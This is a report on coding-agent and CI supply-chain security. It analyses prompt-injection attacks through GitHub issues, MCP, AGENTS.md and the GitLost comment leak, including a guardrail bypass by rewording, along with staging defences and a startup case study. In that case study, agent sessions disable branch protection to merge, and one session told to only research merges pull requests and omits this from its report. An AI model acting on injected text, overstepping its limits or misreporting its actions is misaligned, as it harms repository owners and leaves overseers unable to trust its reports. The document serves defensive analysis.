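| Step | What the outsider had no right to do | Who could do it | Evidence of origin at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: CodeBuild builds a pull request | Read the repository token | The build | The account that opened the pull request |
| Amazon: the outsider commits with the token | Write to the repository | Any holder of the token | A valid token, and the name on the commit |
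| Amazon: the release process packages the extension | Publish the extension | The release process | The commit history |
| Cline: the agent reads an issue | Run commands in Cline's workflow or write to its cache | The agent | The account that opened the issue |
| Cline: the nightly workflow restores the cache | Read the publishing credentials | The nightly workflow | The name of the cache entry |
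| Cline: npm accepts version 2.3.0 | Publish to npm as Cline | Any holder of the token | A valid token, but no record of the build |

CodeBuild meets Gallo's four conditions if the relevant privilege is reading the token. The build had that privilege, which the outsider lacked. The pull request triggered a build, which ran code that read the token.

The outsider made the malicious commit without going through a deputy. GitHub accepted the outsider's valid token, as it would have from anyone who held it. A leaked capability would have worked in the same way.

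AWS's release process was a confused deputy, but this would have been hard to detect. Anyone who can write to the main branch is normally entitled to cause a release, and the stolen token made the outsider look like someone with that access. The commit history did contain a clue, because according to Zenity Labs, the malicious commits came from an account that had posted an angry complaint about Amazon Q in the same repository about twelve hours earlier. A check for unfamiliar names might have caught this, although a more careful attacker could have used a familiar name in Git.

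Requiring a second person's approval would have been a stronger check. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that the attack might have been impossible with robust branch protection, signed commits or short-lived credentials. When AWS removed the code, three people reviewed the change, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for that repository.

In Cline's case, the agent that read the issues was itself a confused deputy. Anyone could open an issue and get a reply. In Gallo's terms, the person who opened the issue had the right to cause a reply but not a shell command. Cline's configuration let the agent do both, and only the model's judgment stopped an issue from causing a command to run. Cline later described this as equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

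The nightly workflow ran on a schedule, so nobody sent it a request and Gallo's third condition is not met. The definition that Rajani and colleagues use still applies, because the outsider affected what the workflow did with its credentials, could not have used them without the workflow, and had nobody's endorsement.

The workflow had no way to check where the cached files came from. It looked them up by a name calculated from the project's list of dependencies. That name indicates what the files should be, but it does not prove what they are or who saved them. GitHub warns that a run restores a cache's contents as they are and advises developers to treat them as untrusted.

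Cached files also enter during the build, so they never go through the steps from working tree to merge or appear in a commit. Even a perfect review of the source code would have missed the altered cache. Cline audited every commit on its main branch from the period and found nothing unauthorized.

The attacker most likely used the cache to get the token, then published version 2.3.0 without using Cline's release workflow. Nothing from the cache seems to have ended up in the release. Earlier releases came with a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source and workflow that produced a package, but 2.3.0 bypassed the workflow and so had none. StepSecurity, where Likhith works, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because the attestation was missing. npm had accepted the release because the token was valid.

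### What the companies changed, and what it costs

AWS and Cline both made changes after the incidents. GitHub, which also runs npm, later changed the shared services that attackers had been exploiting.

| Change | Type of remedy | Cost to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS makes the token harder for build code to read | Narrows a right | Very little |
| AWS lets projects require approval before an outsider's code is built | Separates proposing code from running it | Someone must read the code before any tests have run |
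| Cline removes the agent that read issues | Narrows a right | People sort the issues themselves |
| Cline stops using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials | Separates public input from releases | Slower release builds |
| Cline publishes to npm only through its workflow, with short-lived credentials | Narrows a right and checks origin | No publishing by hand, even in an emergency |
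| GitHub makes the shared cache read-only for runs that outsiders can start | Narrows a right | Some projects need an extra workflow to fill the cache |
| npm offers to hold new versions until a person approves them | Separates uploading from publishing | Someone must approve every version |

AWS also revoked and replaced the exposed token, which ended the outsider's access. A replacement token reduces what its holder can do only if it has fewer permissions than the old one. Wiz recommends giving each CodeBuild project its own token with the minimum permissions, though maintainers then have more tokens to create and track.

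Hiding the token from build code did not fully fix the problem. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz examined four other AWS repositories where CodeBuild was supposed to build only pull requests from approved people. A mistake in the filters let other accounts through. The researchers used it to get a token from one repository, which gave them full administrative control of that repository. They could still reach the token because AWS's new memory protection did not cover one of the build's processes.

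AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours, extended the memory protection and checked its other open-source projects. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to the settings of those four projects, not to CodeBuild. The filters were project settings, but the gap in the memory protection was in CodeBuild. Wiz argues that the protection can never be complete while the credentials remain in the build's memory, and that projects should keep untrusted builds from starting.

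According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, CodeBuild's approval rule requires a trusted contributor to review an outsider's change and then post a comment naming the exact commit to build, so the approval doesn't automatically cover code the outsider adds later. The rule is on by default for new projects.

Until someone approves an outsider's build, CodeBuild marks it as failed, which may discourage newcomers. Maintainers also have to judge the code without test results, which they often use to decide whether a contribution is worth reading. By default, the approval rule exempts anyone with write access to the repository, so a coding agent working through a maintainer's account would not need approval.

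Cline removed the issue-reading agent, which was the simplest repair but also gave up the agent's benefits. Khan had suggested keeping the agent but removing its ability to run arbitrary commands or edit files. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Khan also thought release builds should not use a cache, since knowing what goes into a release matters more than saving a few minutes.

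Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name. A stolen nightly token then could not have been used to publish a production release. Maintainers would have to manage a second publishing identity, and people who test nightly versions would have to switch packages. Cline did not include the separate name in its published list of changes.

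The switch to short-lived credentials mattered because Cline had left an older publishing method enabled. With npm's "trusted publishing", a workflow proves its identity to npm and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. Plate found that Cline had set this up before the attack but still allowed publishing with ordinary tokens, so the safer method gave little protection. Cline now also tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working, which adds a step when maintainers are in a hurry.

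Short-lived credentials don't solve the cache problem, because altered files can run inside the release workflow while it holds a valid credential. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May 2026, attackers altered a cache belonging to TanStack, a JavaScript project, and took a token from the running release process. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes without directly compromising any npm credentials. A provenance attestation may not expose an attack like this, since the release can come from the right workflow and source code.

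The next month, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), GitHub changed its rules so that a run an outsider can start may still read the main branch's shared cache but can no longer save to it. Under this rule, Cline's agent could still have run the outsider's code, but it could not have used the cache to pass altered files to the nightly release. Projects that relied on such runs to fill the cache now need a separate workflow started by a trusted event.

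The rule depends on who can start a run, so it does not verify what trusted runs save. To address this, GitHub suggests signing cached files and checking the signature before using them, or not using caches in releases. Signing directly checks where a file came from, but maintainers then have to keep the signing key away from every workflow that handles outside code. Building a release without a cache is probably easier for most projects.

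Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing. A workflow can upload a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If staged publishing had been required, someone with the token stolen from Cline could have uploaded version 2.3.0 but not released it.

Staged publishing is optional, and it poorly suits nightly releases because someone would have to approve a version every day. The maintainer would also need to know what to look for. In Cline's case, a new installation script and a missing attestation were easy to spot by comparing the release with the previous version. If an altered cache had changed the compiled program instead, the maintainer might have had to rebuild it from source to notice.

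## GitHub's automated agents: separating the agent that proposes from the job that writes

Cline's issue-reading agent could read a stranger's text and run commands in the same job. *Least-privilege staging* splits such work into steps and gives each step only the rights it needs. For example, an agent that reads public issues might propose a comment, which a separate job then posts. GitHub and Anthropic have both built agents with this kind of staging. Their designs restrict where a misled agent can write and what kinds of change it can make, but do much less to control the content of those changes.

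### What staging is meant to prevent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change whatever the user's GitHub credentials allow. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the user's account held one public repository and several private ones.

The researchers, acting as the outsider, opened an issue in the public repository. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions it found in the issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

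This meets Gallo's four conditions. The outsider could not read the private repositories but the agent could, the issue served as the request, and the agent read the repositories. The agent then published the result through the user's account, although the user had only asked it to look at some issues.

Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code. Each tool worked as GitHub designed it, and the leak came from the order in which the agent used them. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. But many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which leaves the model's judgment as the last safeguard.

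Invariant Labs recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and letting it work in only one per session. The one-repository rule would have stopped this leak, because the agent had to read from one repository and write to another. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in recommending these rules, since it offers a product that enforces them. But a team could get much of the same protection by giving the agent a token for a single repository.

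In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower safeguard of its own, in which its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. A scanner can often detect a token by its format, but a salary has no similar feature that marks it as private.

A year later, public issues led to more serious results in automated workflows. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* points out that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer's configuration.

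Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that an account with no rights in the repositories could open an issue and get code to run on the machines running Anthropic's and Google's workflows. In Anthropic's case, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that an attacker could read any file on the machine and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's service. Anthropic needed several patches because Meged found three vulnerabilities, each new one after the company had fixed the last.

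Gemini CLI accepted a settings file from the repository and could run commands in that file before the sandbox started. Google fixed this in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the component that runs it in GitHub workflows. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed the findings.

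### How an issue became an instruction for Codex

The attack on Codex did not require running any of the outsider's code. Codex reads a project's standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. In OpenAI's repository, a run that handled a public issue could also write to that file, and text from the issue ended up there. The next scheduled run read the file and followed that text.

The outsider was allowed to open an issue but not to instruct OpenAI's agent. The first run could write to files in its workspace, as coding agents normally can. The new text was an ambient change for the later run, which had good reason to trust AGENTS.md because the people in charge of a project usually write it.

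Moving the text also hid its origin. GitHub shows which account opened an issue, so a filter can recognize an outsider's text there, but in AGENTS.md the same text looks like the project's own rules. The file's history would at best identify the run that saved the text, and that run was legitimate.

Cline's build cache played a similar role to AGENTS.md, but it carried program files rather than plain language. Signing AGENTS.md would have helped little, because the first run, which wrote the file, could also have signed it.

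Expert Insights describes a cause common to all three products: one stage marks something as safe, and a later stage uses it with more authority than the first decision took into account. Splitting a job into steps doesn't help much if an early step can edit what a later one relies on. A project could make the instruction file read-only while an agent runs, or start every run from a fresh copy of the main branch. Either would break the path from the issue to the later run, but agents could no longer keep useful notes for each other in that file unless a person approved them.

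### GitHub Agentic Workflows: a separate job does the writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A team describes a task in plain language, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation, and a compiler turns that description into an ordinary workflow. The tool left public preview on October 28, 2026, and is now available for every repository on github.com (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

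GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the design, which assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. In an ordinary workflow, all the programs share one environment, so a misled agent could search files and settings for credentials. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and keeps the credentials elsewhere. A proxy holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it. Another container holds the GitHub credentials and gives the agent read-only tools. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

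This isolation makes coding harder, because an agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's other tools. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read the machine's files but not change them, and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from an agent involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility".

Suppose a team wants an agent to fix broken links in its documentation. The agent edits a temporary copy of the files and asks for a pull request through a tool called "safe outputs", which only stores the request. After the agent stops, a series of programs checks whether the team allowed this kind of write and whether the agent exceeded its limit, such as three pull requests per run. The programs also remove secrets and other unwanted content, which can include web addresses. If the request passes, GitHub runs a separate job with its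 own permissions to open the pull request.

The checks run after the agent has stopped, so it can't react to a refusal by looking for a way around it. They also run fixed code instead of relying on a model's judgment, so text in an issue cannot make them allow another kind of write.

On GitHub's own machines, each job starts in a new environment, so the agent does not find another session's half-finished edits or staged deletions, as it might in a shared checkout. The agent can still bring in unwanted changes through a download or a restored cache. If those changes get into the proposed pull request, a rule that permits pull requests will let them through.

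GitHub has also reduced the need for long-lived credentials. Since June 2026, a workflow can use the token built into GitHub Actions instead of one that a person has created and stored, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). The built-in token belongs to the workflow and expires, so it is much less useful to a thief than the npm token that Cline failed to delete.

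The protections depend on how a team sets up its workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the read-only default and the separate write jobs do not cover write permissions a team grants directly or custom jobs it adds. A strict mode catches some mistakes by making the compiler reject a setup in which an outsider's pull request could run with the project's write permissions and secrets, much as one did in Amazon's CodeBuild.

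### Copilot's cloud agent: its own branch and someone else's approval

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes on a task, such as fixing an issue, and works on it unsupervised until it has a pull request ready. Unlike an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows, it pushes its own commits. When GitHub launched it in May 2025, it could push only to branches it had created, so it could not push to the main branch or to branches where people were working.

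GitHub also stopped the person who requested the work from Copilot from giving a required approval. People normally can't approve their own pull requests on GitHub, but Copilot is the author of the ones it opens. Without this rule, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, then approve and merge it when nobody else had read the code.

A separate branch only partly confines an agent. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, which examined the Copilot preview, noted that workflows run with more privileges on a branch inside the repository than on an outsider's fork. Copilot could also edit the workflow files. Code on an unmerged branch might therefore use the project's credentials as soon as a workflow started.

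At launch, GitHub addressed this by holding workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approved them. GitHub offers a similar control for outside contributors, and OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises maintainers who use it to review the proposed changes before approving each run. As with other endorsements, GitHub can record that somebody approved a run, but not whether that person read the workflow file first.

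Two changes in 2026 affect the rule about a second approver. Both concern Copilot's code-review feature, which is separate from the cloud agent that writes code. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the feature has been able since August to automatically review bot-written pull requests, including those from Copilot's cloud agent. On September 1, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could also let the feature approve pull requests. The option is in public preview and off by default.

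Once an administrator turns on the feature, Copilot's approval counts toward the number of approvals a project requires. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, thinks GitHub built the feature better than the headline suggests, but still advises teams to consult someone outside the development team before using it. If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's for code that Copilot wrote, barring the person who requested the change from approving it no longer ensures that a second person reads it. The reviewing model may well find bugs that a busy colleague would miss, but it reads the same pull request, including any misleading text an outsider has put in it.

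### Claude Code on the web: a proxy between the agent and GitHub

Claude Code on the web runs in a cloud sandbox instead of on the developer's computer. As Anthropic described the setup in October 2025, the user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Git connects to a proxy using a credential that works only there. The proxy checks this credential and the requested operation, including whether a push is going to the branch set for the session, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

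The narrow credential connects each push to a session, so the proxy can apply that session's limits before it uses the developer's authority. Unlike Tymshare's system call, the proxy doesn't let the program choose which authority to use.

This gives the agent much less access than the developer's login, which it would use on a laptop. The proxy refuses a push to the wrong branch even if a malicious issue has led the model to attempt it. A program that steals the credential from the sandbox gets far less access than the outsider who took Amazon's token from CodeBuild.

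However, checking a push's destination does not show who made the changes in it. If Claude commits a build tool's stray edit, the proxy will forward it to the permitted branch. A reviewer then has to notice the edit before the merge.

Anthropic has a newer product for that later step. *Claude Approvals* says a policy file can set how many people must approve changes to particular parts of a repository and where Claude may approve. For example, a team could require two people to approve changes to deployment settings and let Claude approve documentation fixes. The check reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't relax the rules for its own approval. If several rules apply, the check uses the strictest.

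The three designs place the rights at different steps:

| Step | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | The agent reads what its token and filters allow and edits a temporary copy | The agent edits a temporary copy | The agent edits a copy in a cloud sandbox |
| Publish the work | A separate job makes only the kinds of write the team has listed | The agent pushes to its own branch | The proxy forwards pushes to the session's branch |
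| Start workflows on the result | The project's settings decide | A person approves the run, under the launch rules | The project's settings decide |
| Approve the merge | The project's rules decide | Someone other than the requester, or Copilot code review if an administrator allows it | The project's rules decide, with Claude Approvals as an option |

### GitLost: private text in a permitted comment

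In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment. These were Noma's test repositories, so the demonstration exposed no customer data. GitHub had guardrails to prevent such a leak, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

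The separate write job could not prevent this leak, because the agent asked only to post a single comment, which the team had permitted. A filter for secrets would have found nothing, because the README contained only ordinary sentences. Those sentences were harmless in the private repository and became a leak only when the job posted them in a public one. To refuse the comment, the job would have needed information about where the text came from, which the text alone doesn't contain.

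The same problem affects pull requests. A team can let an agent open one pull request per run and forbid everything else, but the pull request can still contain private information, a harmful edit or another process's unfinished work. Narrower limits help to some extent, since a job that can only add one of five labels to an issue can leak little. But most of the work people want from a coding agent requires writing text or code freely.

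Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* argues that the agent "never did anything it wasn't authorized to do". The agent did stay within its permissions, as the Tymshare compiler did. By Gallo's test, however, an outsider had the right to make the agent post a reply but not to make it read a private file and publish the contents.

In an interview for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi said that earlier prompt injections mostly manipulated what an agent said, while GitLost manipulates what an agent does with its permissions. The distinction is useful, but Invariant Labs had already demonstrated an attack on an agent's actions in 2025, using a pull request instead of a comment.

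Restricting who can start the agent would not necessarily have helped. By default, only people with write access or higher could trigger a workflow, according to *Security Best Practices* from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group. In Noma's test, an automation assigned the issue, so a check on the account that triggered the run would have examined the automation, not the outsider who had written the text the agent was about to read.

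The provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied could also prevent leaks of private content. Once the agent read a private file, the system would label the agent's output as private and refuse to post it publicly. This would have stopped GitLost however the issue was worded. But it would also block many harmless replies. An agent that had read one private file to understand a bug could no longer answer a public question about the bug, even if the answer revealed nothing private.

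### GitHub's response

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. According to Forkast, GitHub issued no security advisory or public statement and did not request an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Kiteworks reports that Noma still considers the design flawed.

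Whether GitLost is a flaw in the product or a mistake in one workflow depends partly on how much a product should protect its users from their own settings. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats it as a workflow mistake, as its title indicates. This view has good support. According to GitHub, an agentic workflow can read other repositories only if the team configures a personal access token with access to them, so somebody has to choose the broad access that made the leak possible.

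But GitHub designed the system assuming that outsiders would sometimes mislead the agent, and documentation protects only the teams that read it. The combination is also fairly easy to describe: the agent reads text from strangers, can see private repositories and can write in public. GitHub's compiler already rejects one dangerous setup in strict mode and could plausibly warn about this one too, although some teams would have legitimate reasons to override the warning.

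In March, before the disclosure, GitHub had said it would add controls based on whether a repository was public or private and on the role of whoever wrote the content in it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes controls of this kind. A team can restrict an agent to a single repository or to public repositories only, and either setting would have prevented the agent from reading Noma's private README. The filter can only narrow the access that the workflow's token gives.

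A team can also filter items by how far the project trusts them. For example, it can limit an agent that reviews code to content the project has already merged. This filter is much less useful for an agent that sorts new issues, because its job is to read what strangers write. Such an agent rarely needs to see private repositories, so restricting which repositories it can access gives more protection with less inconvenience.

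### What the separation costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. If Copilot finishes a change on Friday evening and nobody approves its workflows until Monday, the project has no test results all weekend. Copilot may also need those results to find its own mistakes. The rule against counting the requester's approval is hardest on small teams. In a team of two, each person has to review everything the other asks Copilot to do. A developer working alone cannot meet even a one-approval requirement without another reviewer, and so has a reason to drop the requirement or let a model give the approval.

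Restricting an agent to one repository per session causes more trouble for work that spans several repositories. If a company renames a function in a shared library and has to update five services that use it, each in its own repository, the agent needs six sessions and can't check in any of them whether all the changes fit together. Somebody has to coordinate the changes and merge them in the right order.

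Companies want agents for this kind of work. GitHub's (2026) announcement of the public preview quotes a representative of Carvana, an online car retailer, praising the product for changes "that span multiple repositories". GitHub supports such changes, but the team has to supply a token that covers all the repositories involved. That token restores some of the access that staging was meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is to list the six repositories by name and to keep the agent from reading public issues or posting public comments while it has access to those repositories. The team then needs a separate workflow for its public work.

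Each workflow also needs settings for the repositories it may read, the writes it may propose and the internet addresses it may contact. These go out of date as a project changes. Somebody soon loosens a limit that is too tight, because it causes a failure, but a team has little reason to revisit one that is too loose, because it causes no trouble on an ordinary day. Kiteworks, which sells access controls, makes a similar point about GitLost, that granting broad access once takes less work than deciding what each task needs. GitHub Next suggests giving workflows an expiry date, which at least stops a forgotten one from running indefinitely, but somebody has to renew the ones that are still useful.

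GitHub has tried to make some of these decisions quick. In the setup described in GitHub's *Example*, a trusted member can approve an issue by adding a certain emoji reaction, which makes it visible to agents that would otherwise ignore it. Another reaction hides it again, and neither requires a change to the configuration. But people also use reactions to agree with a comment or thank its author, so a maintainer who does this out of habit may let the agent read a stranger's text without considering whether it is safe.

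## A fintech startup where agents approved and merged through a person's account

GitHub can refuse to count certain approvals of Copilot's work because Copilot has its own account. An agent that uses a developer's login appears on GitHub as that developer, so GitHub can't apply such a rule to the agent alone. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of records from Bashi AI, a financial-technology startup where agents approved and merged changes through the account of Manji, who was the technical lead.

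### The team, the agents and the rule

A lead and two engineers worked on Bashi's product in one private repository. The lead also ran agent sessions. An orchestrator session planned work and merged finished pull requests, worker sessions took on individual tasks, and a "PM" session gave the engineers' changes a first review. These sessions all used the lead's GitHub account, which had administrator rights. The engineers also used agents, under their own accounts.

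Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects the systems and data its customers depend on. One of the criteria, CC8.1, covers changes to software. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, companies need to separate duties for such changes, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. A careless or dishonest employee then needs at least one other person's agreement to release a change to customers.

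Auditors usually review work after it is finished, so they have to rely on records. ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* describes branch protection as a powerful way to enforce separation of duties. When GitHub blocks any merge that lacks a second account's approval, an auditor can treat each merge as evidence that two people agreed to the change, but only if each account represents one person.

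Bashi adopted a rule of this kind, and the team started working under it on September 28, 2026. A pull request needed approval from an account other than its author's, and automated tests had to pass before it could be merged. According to GitHub, branch protection does not apply to administrators by default, so Bashi also had to extend the rule to them. Otherwise, any session using the lead account could have merged without approval. Manji found no further suspensions of the rule from October 3 onward.

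### Recomputing the rule for every merge

GitHub's settings show only the rules now in force, and Manji did not have the platform's audit log. To find out whether past merges had followed the rule, Manji recomputed it from GitHub's records of each one. A merge passed if it met three conditions:

1. an account other than the author's had approved the pull request before the merge;
2. the required check had passed before the merge;
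3. the approval and the check both named the exact commit that GitHub merged.

The third condition is necessary because a pull request can change after someone has approved it. If an engineer approves a pull request and an agent adds a commit five minutes later, the approval covers only the earlier version.

The study covered 786 merged pull requests. A bot that updates dependencies had opened 63 of them, leaving 723 for the main analysis. Manji linked 657 of the 786 to agents, some through explicit markers and some by inference. Manji also matched the lead account's GitHub activity to commands in saved session transcripts to identify approvals and merges that a session had submitted.

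| Period | Non-bot merges | Approval named the merged commit | Check passed on the merged commit | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 28 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| From October 3, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| From October 3, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

The rule was not yet in force in the first period, so the low rate doesn't mean that the team broke it 288 times. The tests had nearly always passed before the merge, but 264 merges had no prior approval from a second account.

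The perfect result on the main branch is good evidence that GitHub enforced the rule there, because Manji calculated it from GitHub's own records and not from logs the agents had written. However, it covers only two weeks at one company, and Manji also directed the agents, administered the repository and chose which incidents to record. The paper acknowledges that having an engineer re-run the calculation would be a stronger check.

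### Whose approvals were they?

Of the 263 merges into the main branch, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The lead's sessions had opened 185 of those 192 pull requests. The other 71 merges (27%) had a valid approval only from the lead's account, and a session had submitted each of those approvals.

The pattern was the same over the slightly longer period from September 28. Of the lead account's approvals on the engineers' pull requests, 88 still counted at the end of the study, and sessions submitted all of them. Most went through a small program that checked whether the tests had passed on the latest commit and then approved the pull request.

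In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also showed signs that an engineer's agent had worked on it. In those cases, one agent had helped build the change and another had submitted the approval, while GitHub's record named two people. The other 14 changes showed no such signs, but agents don't always leave them.

The transcripts contain the approval commands for these 71 changes, but they do not show whether the lead read the code. The lead may have read a change and told a session to approve it, or told a session to approve anything that passed the PM session's review, or the session may have decided by itself. Manji kept no record of which approvals were personal decisions, so even the person named on them cannot now tell which those were.

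Whether the session was a confused deputy depends on the same missing fact, which is whether the lead or the session decided to approve the change. An engineer could not merge into the main branch without a second account's approval, so the lead's account supplied a right that the engineer lacked. If the lead accepted the change, that was an endorsement in the sense Rajani and colleagues use, and the session only passed it on. If the session decided to approve it, the engineer's change reached the main branch on the lead's authority without the lead's endorsement. A general instruction to approve whatever passes the tests falls between these cases, because the lead would have endorsed a procedure without seeing the change.

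Larger studies have the same difficulty. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of those, a person had reviewed the change first, so the account that merged it probably didn't make the decision.

This suggests agents have almost no authority over merges. But Chung and Hassan identify agents by the type and name of their GitHub accounts, so an agent using an ordinary personal account would count as a person. Their method would probably have classified the merges at Bashi as human. They also note that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in the data.

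A missing approval can be equally hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories had no recorded review or only reviews by agents. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment. At Bashi, the approvals exist, but nobody can confirm whether a person read the changes.

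### What an auditor would make of them

Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production, which included 43 of the 71 by the end of the study. The auditor would probably assume that the technical lead had made each approval personally. Manji thinks a company should disclose that agents submit such approvals and have a record showing that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. No auditor has assessed Bashi's evidence, so this is only a prediction, and Manji knows the records well but has an obvious interest in the outcome.

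Other companies are also unsure what auditors will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance-software company Vanta, someone considering AI reviews with no human approver asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit that way. That company would at least be telling its auditor that a model had approved the change, whereas an auditor at Bashi would have no reason to ask, because the agents' approvals were made through a person's account.

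### Protection that the agents could switch off

The lead account's administrator rights let sessions change the rule as well as approve pull requests under it. On September 25, a session extended branch protection to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that extension. That session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring the extension more than two hours later. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval, although the team had not yet begun working under the rule.

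Similar changes continued afterwards. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From September 30, under a recorded emergency change, scripts switched off the protection for administrators before each merge and switched it back on after.

These suspensions account for most of the failures in the second row of the table. Of the 18 merges that failed, 17 broke the rule and one went into a branch the rule did not cover. The team later approved 13 of the 17, but never the other four. SOC 2 distinguishes between late approval in a recorded emergency and no approval, so an auditor might accept many of the 13.

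Agents made every branch protection change that Manji found in the transcripts. People may have made others through GitHub's website, which the transcripts do not cover. ISACA says that letting engineers modify branch rules at will is a common flaw. Bashi had given the same ability to every session that used the lead's login.

With protection off, the team depended on its merge script, but on October 1 the script recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not. After someone or something re-ran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check's result. In three cases the tests had already failed when the script merged the change, and in the fourth they had not started. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may have been harmless. The script now reads the required check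 directly.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The six failures after October 3 all came from one command. Agents had divided a redesign of the product's interface into a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one would merge into the main branch, and each of the others would merge into the branch below it. On October 14, one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and wrote a review for each.

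The orchestrator then merged the upper seven pull requests, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when the orchestrator merged that pull request, its approval was for an outdated commit and the tests had not run on the new commit. Six of the seven were merged this way. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges and all passed.

Bashi protected only its main and production branches, so the command broke no rule and went through. When the combined change reached the bottom pull request, GitHub cancelled the earlier approval. An engineer approved the new version about half an hour later, the tests passed, and the 1,325 changed lines went into the main branch.

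Manji considers it reasonable to check only the combined change, and the final approval did cover all of it. But GitHub's history attributes the seven intermediate merges to the technical lead, although the orchestrator planned and carried them out. It is also unclear whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the eight separate reviews would suggest. The speed matters less, since a person could have run the same loop just as quickly.

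### Instructions without enforcement

The lead also tried to limit the sessions by telling them what not to do. On August 19, a session received instructions to research a question, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The session left these actions out of its report, so the team learned of them from a routine query.

Bashi turned corrections like this one into standing rules that later sessions would read. Manji reviewed 45 corrections written between September 21 and October 8. A technical mechanism enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the remaining 35 existed only as written instructions. A model helped with this classification and nobody repeated it independently, so the exact split is uncertain. The split also doesn't measure how often agents broke the 35 rules.

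Some of them may have worked well, and many corrections, such as a preferred writing style, would hardly need a technical barrier, but a ban on merging needs one. Branch protection now blocks unapproved merges into the main branch, but a session told only to do research can still merge any pull request that already has an approval.

### What the engineers said about reviewing

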